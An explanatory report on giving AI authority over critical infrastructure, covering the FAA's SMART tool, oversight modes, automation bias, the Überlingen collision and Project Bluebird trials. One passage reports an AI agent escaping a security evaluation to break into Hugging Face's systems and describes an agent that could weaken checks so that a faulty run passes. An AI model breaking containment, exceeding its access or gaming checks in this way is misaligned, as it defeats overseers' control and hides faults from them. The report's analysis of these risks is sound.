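# Handing critical infrastructure such as traffic control to advanced AI: risk, oversight and liability

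## What critical infrastructure control involves and what AI does in it today

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would quickly endanger life, health, safety or the economy, such as air traffic control, electricity and water supply. American law has used a similar test since 2001, when the USA PATRIOT Act limited the term to systems whose loss would gravely damage national security, the economy or public health. Both definitions depend on the consequences of loss rather than the technology, so a waterworks whose staff open the valves by hand is as critical as one that runs on software.

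A critical infrastructure control system performs many separate tasks, or functions, such as timing a traffic signal or keeping two aircraft apart. When considering automation, it is most useful to start by distinguishing these functions by how much time they allow for a decision. Some decisions can wait an hour for a second opinion, while others must take effect in less time than a person needs to read a warning.

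### Layers of control

Flow management is the slowest-paced work in air traffic control. Hours or sometimes days before departure, traffic managers compare the number of flights bound for an airport or a stretch of airspace with the number it can handle, which depends on the weather, the open runways and the controllers on shift. If there are too many flights, they hold some on the ground, reroute them or space them further apart. A poor decision mostly causes delays and wastes fuel, and managers usually have time to correct it.

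Once aircraft are flying, controllers keep them apart minute by minute. Each controller watches a block of airspace on a screen and radios pilots instructions on heading, height and speed. The minimum distance they must keep between aircraft is called separation, and in high-altitude American airspace it is normally five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two airliners flying towards each other at cruising speed would close a gap of five nautical miles in about 20 seconds, so a controller has to see a conflict coming well before the aircraft get that close.

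The last layer is on board the aircraft. Airliners carry a collision warning device called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. About 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and the devices on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. No controller approves the instruction, and pilots must follow it even if a controller orders otherwise.

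Road signals and power grids have comparable layers, though the fastest layer of a grid works in fractions of a second.

| Time available | Air traffic | Road signals | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or longer | Traffic managers match flights to capacity | Engineers draw up timing plans for rush hour, night and weekend | Operators forecast demand and schedule power stations for the next day |
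| Minutes | Controllers keep aircraft separated | Engineers or software adjust green times to the traffic | Operators and dispatch software reset the output of power stations, often every five minutes |
| Seconds or less | The onboard warning tells pilots to climb or descend | A monitor in the roadside cabinet sets the lights flashing if it detects conflicting greens | Relays disconnect a faulty line; generators correct small changes in frequency |

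Machines have had authority over the tasks in the bottom row for decades. A relay has to cut off a faulty line in a tenth of a second, too fast for a person to approve, so engineers let it act without approval and kept its task narrow enough to specify in full. AI is a different kind of machine, and it is being introduced mainly in the top row, where decisions depend on forecasts and on weighing one group's delay against another's.

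### What "AI" refers to

People use the word for at least three technologies, which fail in different ways and need different checks.

Fixed-rule automation, such as the collision warning, the relay and the signal monitor, follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, which set a response for each condition. It can still do the wrong thing in a situation its designers did not foresee, but an inspector can compare its behaviour with a written specification.

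A learned model has no such specification. Engineers choose its general form and a goal, and a computer then sets the model's internal numbers from past examples. The model typically produces a forecast, such as how many aircraft will need a runway at six o'clock or where a storm will be by then. Engineers check it by testing it on cases it did not learn from, but success in ordinary weather is only weak evidence of how it will perform in a kind of storm that hardly appears in the data.

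General-purpose AI agents are the most recent addition. Each is built on a large language model, takes instructions in ordinary words, chooses its own steps and operates other software to carry them out. One agent can do many different jobs, so its owner finds it hard to list in advance everything it might do.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, deals with at least two kinds of AI. Its new planning platform, SMART, relies on predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, according to Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Peraton, the contractor that oversees the FAA's modernisation programme, says it is deploying "agentic AI". FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) reports that this technology goes through about 1.5 million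 records a day, including work schedules and timelines, to catch delays in the programme; it does not direct aircraft.

Confusion over the technology can lead people to test for the wrong fault. In October 2026 House Democrats worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Hallucination, the confident invention of facts, is the characteristic fault of language models. If Davis has the technology right, SMART is more likely to make a bad forecast, such as predicting a gap in a line of storms that closes before the flights get there. That fault needs a different test, mainly comparing past forecasts with what then happened.

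Three vendors competed to build a digital twin, a computer replica of the national airspace. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in May that all three replicas represented the airspace's workings "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret because his remark doesn't specify what the vendors measured, and an average doesn't show when the errors occur. If they cluster on stormy days, the replicas are least accurate when traffic managers need them most.

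Learned models are also used in the other two infrastructures. Google's Green Light project uses Google Maps data to work out how traffic stops and starts at a junction, and recommends changes to the signal timing. It is an advisory system, which means it recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person, in this case the city's own engineers. Older adaptive signal systems such as SCATS, which began in Sydney, act by themselves within limits that engineers set. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator uses forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit group whose model predicts solar output from satellite images of cloud. These forecasts are also advisory, and control-room engineers take them into account when they decide how much spare generation to keep ready.

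### The SMART platform

The developer of SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that had already sold similar software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. In June 2026 the company won a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The contract also pays for a second system, the new technology backbone of the FAA's national command centre, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, though press reports often give the full sum as the price of SMART alone.

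Limited use of the FAA's AI data platform began on 21 September 2026 around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three large airports of the Washington region. The platform combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity. Its purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* states that the tool "isn't meant to improve safety".

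People review SMART's recommendations at several stages. According to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward suggestions to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. Airlines then have their own choice, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). SMART is therefore part of the planning layer and is used by traffic managers, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

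Early results are favourable but small. The FAA says that by 10 November SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total saving of about 30 hours of flying time. Delta Air Lines, which supports the project, told the Atlanta newspaper that FAA facilities in its area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 per cent. The figures do not show whether managers accepted the recommendations because they were good or because they were too busy to scrutinise most of them. They also do not show what the same managers would have done with their existing tools.

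### The dispute over SMART

The FAA and the developer defend SMART by pointing to its limits. The agency said in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* that SMART "cannot be used to replace the critical role air traffic controllers play". The tool also cannot take over an aircraft. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, went further in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, saying that "the machine never makes a decision".

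Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, demanded on launch day that the FAA suspend the system immediately, saying the agency was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports his complaint that, from what he had been told, controllers had neither helped design SMART nor received training on it before the launch. By 2 October a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries, as Graham reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). A week later he still helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking for a pause. His position is best read as a demand for evidence, since he wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified tests, with the findings made public.

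The controllers' union has been more reserved than either side. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association said that it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, and so could not judge what the tool would mean for controllers (WBOI, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). In November it added that new technology should complement controllers' judgement, not replace it. The people who handle the resulting traffic therefore had no organised say in how the FAA tried out the tool, though neither statement rejects it.

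The FAA seems to be right that SMART does not give instructions to aircraft, since none of the agency's critics has produced an example of it doing so. But flow decisions still affect controllers' work because they determine how many aircraft reach a controller's airspace and when. That is why Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy could promise that SMART would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers". For the same reason, a bad forecast can add to controllers' workload, even if the software is kept separate from their own equipment.

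In their letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed and signed its standard safety risk document, how SMART performed in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether anyone recorded when staff overrode a recommendation. They also cited a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which requires prior testing, independent review and operator training, and asked whether the Department of Transportation had applied that label to SMART. Officials have since said that phased testing and employee training came before the wider rollout, Davis reports, but that assurance does not supply the documents the letter requested.

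The letter also asked what results would count as success in the planned 90-day evaluation, which was supposed to come before any nationwide use. The FAA did not wait for the 90 days to pass. Delta flights from Atlanta were already accepting SMART's reroutes on 4 November, and on 10 November, day 50, the agency announced an extension to all 22 of the centres that handle high-altitude traffic. (The nationwide ground stop three days later had a different origin, the installation of a network router, according to Bedford's testimony in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).)

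Bedford defended the expansion before a House subcommittee on 1 December, in a hearing covered by MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had widened its use because aviation companies wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. He described a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture and forced 19 flights to divert from Reagan National, and argued that SMART's predictions could have helped planners route around it. That may be true, but reviewing one storm afterwards doesn't test the tool. When Representative Hank Johnson pressed him for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned an embedded safety officer but named no benchmark. This is the weakest part of the FAA's case, because the trial has a fixed length but no stated standard for passing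 or failing.

The risks may soon move closer to the controllers. On 2 December, Duffy went before a Senate subcommittee to defend a request for a further $50.1 billion. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*, it includes $600 million for strategic traffic flow tools, the layer at which SMART works, and $7.2 billion for a common automation platform and new controller workstations. Controllers use these last two systems to manage traffic minute by minute.

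Representative April McClain Delaney, another leader of the October letter, wanted the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong". When a tool only advises, there is at least a manager who accepted the advice. The harder cases are those in which a system far more capable than SMART carries out its own decisions. They raise the questions of which functions such a system could safely take over, how the risk grows with the number of people it serves and how badly they need the service, who would oversee it, and who would pay for the harm when it failed.

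## How much authority a system holds, and when human oversight is real

Several arrangements lie between a tool that only advises and a system that carries out its own decisions. They differ in what a person must do before an action takes effect and in what happens if that person does nothing.

### Degrees of authority

With an advisory system such as SMART, people carry out the action themselves. A system that acts after approval prepares an action, such as a sequence of switching steps on a power line, and waits for a person to confirm it. A supervised system acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it. A system with the highest degree of authority acts without routine supervision, so nobody watches it work, although people may study its records afterwards.

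The most important distinction is between systems that need a person's approval to act and systems that a person only supervises. If an engineer must approve a switching sequence, the switches stay as they are while the engineer takes a phone call, but if the engineer is only supervising, the system moves them during the call. Delegated authority therefore starts with supervised action, because it covers the decisions a system may put into effect without a person first approving them.

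*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches four modes of oversight to infrastructure tasks. Three correspond to degrees of authority: "human-in-the-loop" to approval, "human-on-the-loop" to supervision, and "human-out-of-the-loop" to action without routine supervision.

| Degree of authority | If the person does nothing | Example | Tasks that Sharma and Pursiainen assign to it |
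|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing happens | SMART suggests a reroute | No separate mode |
| Action after approval | Nothing happens | Software prepares a switching sequence and waits | Restoring service after a failure, reconfiguring a network |
| Action under supervision | The action goes ahead | Adaptive signals retime a junction while an engineer watches | Steady running, predictive maintenance |
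| Action without routine supervision | The action goes ahead | A relay disconnects a faulty line | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping a cascade of electrical failures |

Sharma and Pursiainen reserve their remaining mode, "human-in-command", for crises such as a large-scale infrastructure failure, when the trade-offs become political and ethical. In this mode, people set the goals, the safety limits and the point at which the system must call for help. But somebody has to set limits for every system, including the relay, so this mode is better understood as a requirement for every system than as a further step on the scale of authority.

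Sharma and Pursiainen base their matching on standards and crisis research rather than on a trial. Their main principle, that the degree of authority should depend on the consequences of an error and the time available, is sound, but these two criteria can conflict. A cascading blackout must be stopped faster than a person can approve the action, yet stopping it is also among the most consequential things a grid operator does. Sharma and Pursiainen let the machine act in this case, provided that its design and safeguards assure safety. Engineers must then use design and testing to provide in advance the check that a person's approval would otherwise provide.

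An older scale, published by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, divides the range more finely, into ten steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) builds on it to offer a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. On the first step, the person does everything. On the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. On the sixth, it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts, and on the tenth it acts without regard to the person. If an engineer has ten seconds to veto a proposal but needs a minute to understand it, the system in practice acts alone, even though the arrangement counts as supervision on paper.

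Parasuraman and colleagues also divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An airliner's collision warning system gathers the data, analyses it and chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilots only fly it. The pilots would seem to be in charge if we looked only at the last stage.

It can be hard to predict from a system's place on such a scale how it will change people's work. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves stressed that automation changes this work rather than merely replacing part of it. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with a colleague's criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Inspectors who know from the scale what a system is allowed to do still have to watch the control room to learn what the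 operators do.

### Authority, capability and access

Authority is permission to act, capability is what a system can do, and technical access is what its connections and passwords let it reach. A protective relay has very little capability but full authority over its one task. A solar forecasting model may forecast better than every engineer on site and have no authority. A contractor's login might open a waterworks' valves even though nobody has given the contractor permission to operate them.

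A system's access can easily exceed its authority, because it often needs broad access to do a narrow job. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent must be able to change the run's settings, but the same access lets it loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic check so that the run finishes and the underlying fault stays hidden.

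He also discusses an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI security evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed them one by one. The agent had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, but it was capable of breaking in, and the barrier that should have kept it out failed.

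Calling a system "advisory" therefore limits its authority only if a technical barrier stops it from acting. If a tool's account can also send commands to a substation, a fault or an intruder can cause the tool to operate equipment it was only meant to advise on. Engineers can prevent this by giving the tool a read-only connection. DeBardeleben suggests a sensible general test, which is that the case for trusting a system must be stronger the more the system can change and the harder those changes are to undo.

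### Does a recommendation leave the person in charge?

Even if the barrier holds and a tool can only recommend, a person has effective control over the decision only if they have time to consider the recommendation, the information to check it, the competence to judge it and the practical power to refuse it. Someone who has only the right to refuse has nominal control. Defenders of such tools argue that the decision remains human because nothing happens until a person acts, and that person is free to refuse. Their argument holds only when all four conditions are met.

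Time is the easiest condition to verify because it is mostly arithmetic. If a proper check takes four minutes and a tool sends 30 recommendations an hour, each hour's recommendations take two hours to check. A single reviewer must then skip at least half of the checks, even if the manual requires all of them.

A person who checks a tool against the tool's own sources lacks the independent information needed to catch its mistakes. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give an invented example of a power grid where an AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure. A tired operator accepts it. If the operator had looked up the procedure in the corrupted source, the unsafe action would still have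 seemed correct.

Operators become less able to oversee systems as the systems improve. A traffic manager cannot rework one of SMART's forecasts by hand and can judge only whether it looks plausible. Operators may also lose skills they no longer practise.

People can lose the power to refuse without any change in the rules. It happened at the Zurich control centre on the night of 1 July 2002, shortly before two aircraft under its control collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes a controller working alone while technicians modified the equipment around him. One of them asked to switch off the main telephone system, and the controller refused because he needed it. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, and the controller gave way. The backup line then turned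 out to be faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own equipment had warned him of the conflict two minutes before the collision, tried to phone Zurich and could not get through.

The same controller also did not know that the technical work had disabled the visual alert that normally warned of aircraft on converging paths. His colleagues had not told him, and his screen did not show it. He held full formal authority over the airspace, and the investigators saw no reason to doubt his general competence. The example therefore shows how a capable person can lose effective control in an ordinary control room with no AI.

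### Automation bias

People may also defer to a machine even when they have the means to check it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads people to miss problems the machine did not point out, or to follow the machine's advice against other evidence in front of them.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only their gauges, while others also had an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were accurate.

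The previous experiment tested students, not controllers, on a laboratory task that carried no danger. *Automation in future air traffic management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) came closer to real work by giving air traffic controllers a simulated aid that pointed out conflicts. While the aid was reliable, the controllers detected conflicts better and had a lower mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at spotting it than when they worked without the aid. Both experiments are older than today's AI, so their exact rates do not carry over to a tool such as SMART. But they do show that adding a human reviewer to a machine doesn't simply add the reviewer's unaided skill to the machine's.

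The key measure of oversight for an advisory tool is the share of its bad recommendations that people catch. If a tool makes 50 recommendations a day and one in a hundred is bad, it makes a bad one every two days on average. If reviewers catch 35 per cent of these, as the students did, one gets through about every three days. If they catch 95 per cent, one gets through every 40 days. An acceptance rate, such as the 86 per cent reported for SMART in Atlanta, doesn't show what share of bad recommendations reviewers catch. A better test would be to mix known bad recommendations with good ones in a simulator and count how many of the bad ones reviewers reject.

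### Whether better design can restore judgement

Designers can reply that these are failures of bad control rooms, and that good interfaces, training and workload limits would make human judgement effective again. The Zurich case partly supports them. According to BFU, the missing visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving the controller ample time to keep the aircraft apart. An audible alarm sounded only once, 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the room noticed it. The investigators recommended three changes that would each give controllers more time or information: at least two controllers on duty at all times, a clear indication when the alert is unavailable, and an alarm that continues until the controller acknowledges it.

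Some experimental evidence also supports training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had met rare failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but even they did not always check enough. In a further experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

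Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators, and recommend systems that show only the most relevant information. This would help a busy controller, but it also means the system selects what the controller sees. That increases the system's influence over the decision even if its formal authority stays the same. Operators therefore need a way to see what the filter has left out.

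On balance, the designers' reply is convincing for slow work such as flow management, where a manager has an hour and can consult a separate weather forecast. It is weak where decisions take seconds, or where the system's judgement is better than any available reviewer's. Overruling such a system will often make things worse, but a reviewer who never overrules it adds nothing. People could still check simple matters, such as whether a plan puts two aircraft at the same height, but ordinary software can do that faster. In both cases it is more honest to say that the system holds the authority, and to judge the system on that basis.

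Aviation already gives priority to an automated system for one function, collision avoidance. *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), recommends training pilots to always follow the onboard collision warning, even if they believe they can see the other aircraft. The Überlingen collision helps explain why the bulletin recommends training pilots to follow the system rather than question it.

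### The Überlingen collision

A Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus, which he had to handle from a second workstation on a different radio frequency, and he noticed the conflict late. BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data.

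| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | The onboard devices alert both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend. At the same moment its device orders a climb, and the Boeing's device orders a descent |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
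| 22 | The Boeing's device orders a faster descent |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev's device orders a faster climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight had pointed out the device's command to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the aircraft descended faster.

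The controller did not know that he was contradicting the onboard devices, because they sent no message to the ground and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the warning came, because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. It took 23 seconds before the crew could report the descent, and their message overlapped with a call from the Airbus. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

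The devices could not correct the situation either. They can reverse their instructions if a crew goes the wrong way, but only if several conditions are met, including that the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. BFU found that the situation did not meet the conditions. When the Boeing's crew correctly obeyed the order to descend faster, the difference in height between the aircraft shrank. BFU wrote that with both aircraft descending, "the outcome was left to chance".

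According to BFU, without the onboard devices the controller's late instruction would still have averted the collision, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended beneath it. If both crews had obeyed their devices, the Boeing would have descended and the Tupolev would have climbed. Either authority on its own would probably have kept the two apart. They collided because the Boeing's crew obeyed its device and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

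Aviation should still have more than one protection against collisions. Airliners carry the device because controllers sometimes miss a conflict, as this controller nearly did. A second protection reduces the risk if it can catch the first one's mistakes, but two sources of instructions become dangerous when they direct the same pilots at once and nobody has settled which takes priority.

### Which instruction has priority

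In a letter to governments the month after the collision, ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, recalled that its 1997 training guidance had instructed pilots to follow the device if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. Other documents were less clear. ICAO's own operating procedures left pilots to use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide described the device as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority. BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident. The Tupolev's crew had completed training on the device but could not practise with it because the flight simulators were not equipped for it.

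A similar conflict had occurred before Überlingen. In January 2001 two large airliners nearly collided over Japan, injuring people on board. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes the same two factors in both cases: a controller's instruction that conflicted with the onboard warning, and a crew that manoeuvred against the warning. The Japanese investigation's recommendations led ICAO to strengthen its procedures while Überlingen was still under investigation. The revised text, in ICAO (2003), made explicit that the warning takes priority over the controller and that pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The main exception is when following the collision warning would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over it.

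The device gets priority in those few seconds because its data are faster and more accurate than a controller's radar, as FlightGlobal reports, and because the controller may not know that a warning has sounded. A pilot who departs from the instruction for what seems a good reason can also ruin the manoeuvre, because the other aircraft is already moving on the assumption that both will comply. This is why the BFU objected to German regulations that called the warning a "recommendation". Pilots still move the controls, but the device has the authority to decide for this narrow function.

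People do not always follow a clear rule. In June 2011 two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew first followed the onboard warning, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum. The rule also depends on the controller knowing when to stay silent. ICAO's procedures forbid controllers to alter an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a warning, but at Überlingen the report came late and the controller did not hear it. Both BFU and ICAO therefore proposed work on sending the warning automatically to the controller's equipment.

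A future AI system that keeps aircraft apart could give instructions that conflict with those of its human supervisor. For example, it might tell one aircraft to climb and another to descend. The supervisor might see the first aircraft rising towards a third and order it down, without knowing about the other instruction. This override would replace only half of a coordinated plan, which may be more dangerous than following either the original plan or a complete plan from the supervisor. An emergency override therefore has to cover every aircraft in the manoeuvre. It also needs a cut-off, measured in seconds before the predicted collision, after which everyone follows a single authority named in the rules beforehand.

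## Reliability: competence, rare failures and staying within assigned authority

Giving a machine priority over people, as aviation does with the collision warning, makes sense only if the machine is reliable. "Reliable" can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The system does the job well in the conditions it normally meets | Qualified examiners grade it on realistic cases that its developers have not seen |
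| Rare failures | The system hardly ever does something disastrous | A record long enough to reveal rare events, or engineering evidence that can stand in for one |
| Staying within authority | The system takes only the actions its owner has assigned to it | Technical barriers, and tests in which overstepping would help it finish the task |

A relay can do only one simple job, but it rarely fails and cannot act outside that job. A highly skilled technician still needs supervision if she keeps adjusting other teams' equipment.

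### The Project Bluebird trial

Some of the best public evidence on competence comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's airspace. More than 40 experts work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. They have built a digital twin of the high-altitude airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles, and several competing programs, called agents, that direct simulated aircraft in it.

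*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which two AI agents took a version of the test that NATS gives trainee controllers in their five-month basic course. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights and keeps adjusting them to find a safe and efficient plan. Neither is a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), so the trial cannot show how well such a model would do.

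Each agent handled traffic in three 30-minute simulated runs in Medway, a fictional block of airspace. The organisers kept these exercises hidden until the test, as they do with human trainees. An instructor watched each run and scored four competencies: safety, controlling (steering aircraft effectively), planning, and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height). A certified assessor then read the reports and graded each competency. There is no pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The assessor may forgive a small isolated error but not a repeated flaw.

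| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit heights a fixed condition of every plan. Its highly optimised paths looked less like the orderly, repeatable techniques that instructors teach. Hawk's first version let aircraft miss their exit heights three times. Its developers then changed the rules so that it detected conflicts and moved aircraft into position earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the right height. Part of that gain may be specific to the exercises, since the developers had read detailed reports on Hawk's mistakes in January.

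Speed also affected the first result. Richard Cannon, who leads the AI research at NATS, said in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so it could keep up with the test in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blamed processing power rather than the agent's method, and he may well be right, but a controller that cannot finish its plan in time is not yet competent.

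The trial was easier than the human version because it left out radio communication (the agents sent their instructions straight to the simulator) and personal qualities such as resilience after a mistake. The grading seems fair to machines. At least seven instructors independently scored the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and were about equally consistent on both groups. Agreement between instructors was moderate, with an average correlation of 0.59 between their rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The overall pattern of grades is therefore more reliable than any single score.

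### Why the agents failed on safety

In their comments on both agents, the assessors note that no aircraft lost separation. The agents still failed because the course teaches controllers to ensure separation, which is a stricter standard than maintaining it. Every instruction must leave the aircraft safe even if the controller never gives another one.

Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the altitude of another crossing its path. A controller might calculate that the two will pass six nautical miles apart, one more than the minimum, and allow the full climb. If the wind changes or the pilot responds slowly, the extra mile disappears. The approved technique is to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed, which keeps them separated even if the radio fails.

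The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. If those six all came from one set of three exercises, they averaged one every 15 minutes. Each time, the aircraft stayed apart partly because nothing unexpected happened. Hawk would have received full marks if only losses of separation had been counted. This is a good reason to be wary when an operator offers "no incidents" as proof of safety, and to ask how often the system depended on luck.

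The assessors were right to hold a machine to the human standard of leaving aircraft in a safe position. People need this rule because they get distracted. A computer can recheck every path every few seconds and correct it, which handles some surprises, such as a change in the wind. But a correction is useless if it doesn't reach the aircraft in time, as can happen when the radio fails or a pilot is slow to respond.

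### Later Bluebird agents and the shadow trial

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent designed to address this problem. Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic before it commits to a plan. It tries out different winds and slow pilots, and checks what would happen if the aircraft received no instructions for 15 minutes. When it finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions in order of preference and simulates the whole sector again in case the solution has created another conflict. If nothing works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a human controller, a last resort that the developers count as a failure.

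Mallard did well in early tests on a few training scenarios, but it has not yet taken the full test that Hawk failed. It also assumes orderly routes, pilots who comply, and no severe weather or system failures. Such assumptions help define a system's operating limits, the conditions and range of actions within which it has been shown to work and is allowed to act. People might have to take over from Mallard when a storm disrupts the routes and the work is hardest.

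In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers the older agents, Hawk and Falcon, at work, with a display of which aircraft each agent was taking into account. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case Hawk treated an aircraft as a threat although it was only 12 knots faster than the one ahead and would need 25 minutes to close a gap of five nautical miles. Hawk can therefore be too cautious as well as not cautious enough, so widening its safety margins alone would not fix it.

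The next stage is a shadow trial, in which a system receives live data and makes decisions that are recorded but not carried out. Karp and Iannotta described NATS's plan to run one in 2026 in *Aerospace America*. An agent would direct digital copies of real aircraft while human controllers handled the real ones, and researchers would compare the agent's performance with the controllers'. Data would flow only outwards from the control centre, so the agent could not send instructions to the real aircraft.

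*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still lists the live trial as an aim, and Procter and colleagues' November study again used a simulated sector. The most detailed published evidence on these agents therefore comes from simulation.

A shadow trial would test whether an agent can cope with live, untidy data, but it is a weaker test of the consequences of the agent's decisions. If the agent turns the digital copy of an aircraft left while the real controller keeps the aircraft on course, the two follow different paths. From then on, researchers can only estimate the consequences of the agent's decision from the simulator.

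### Language models as controllers

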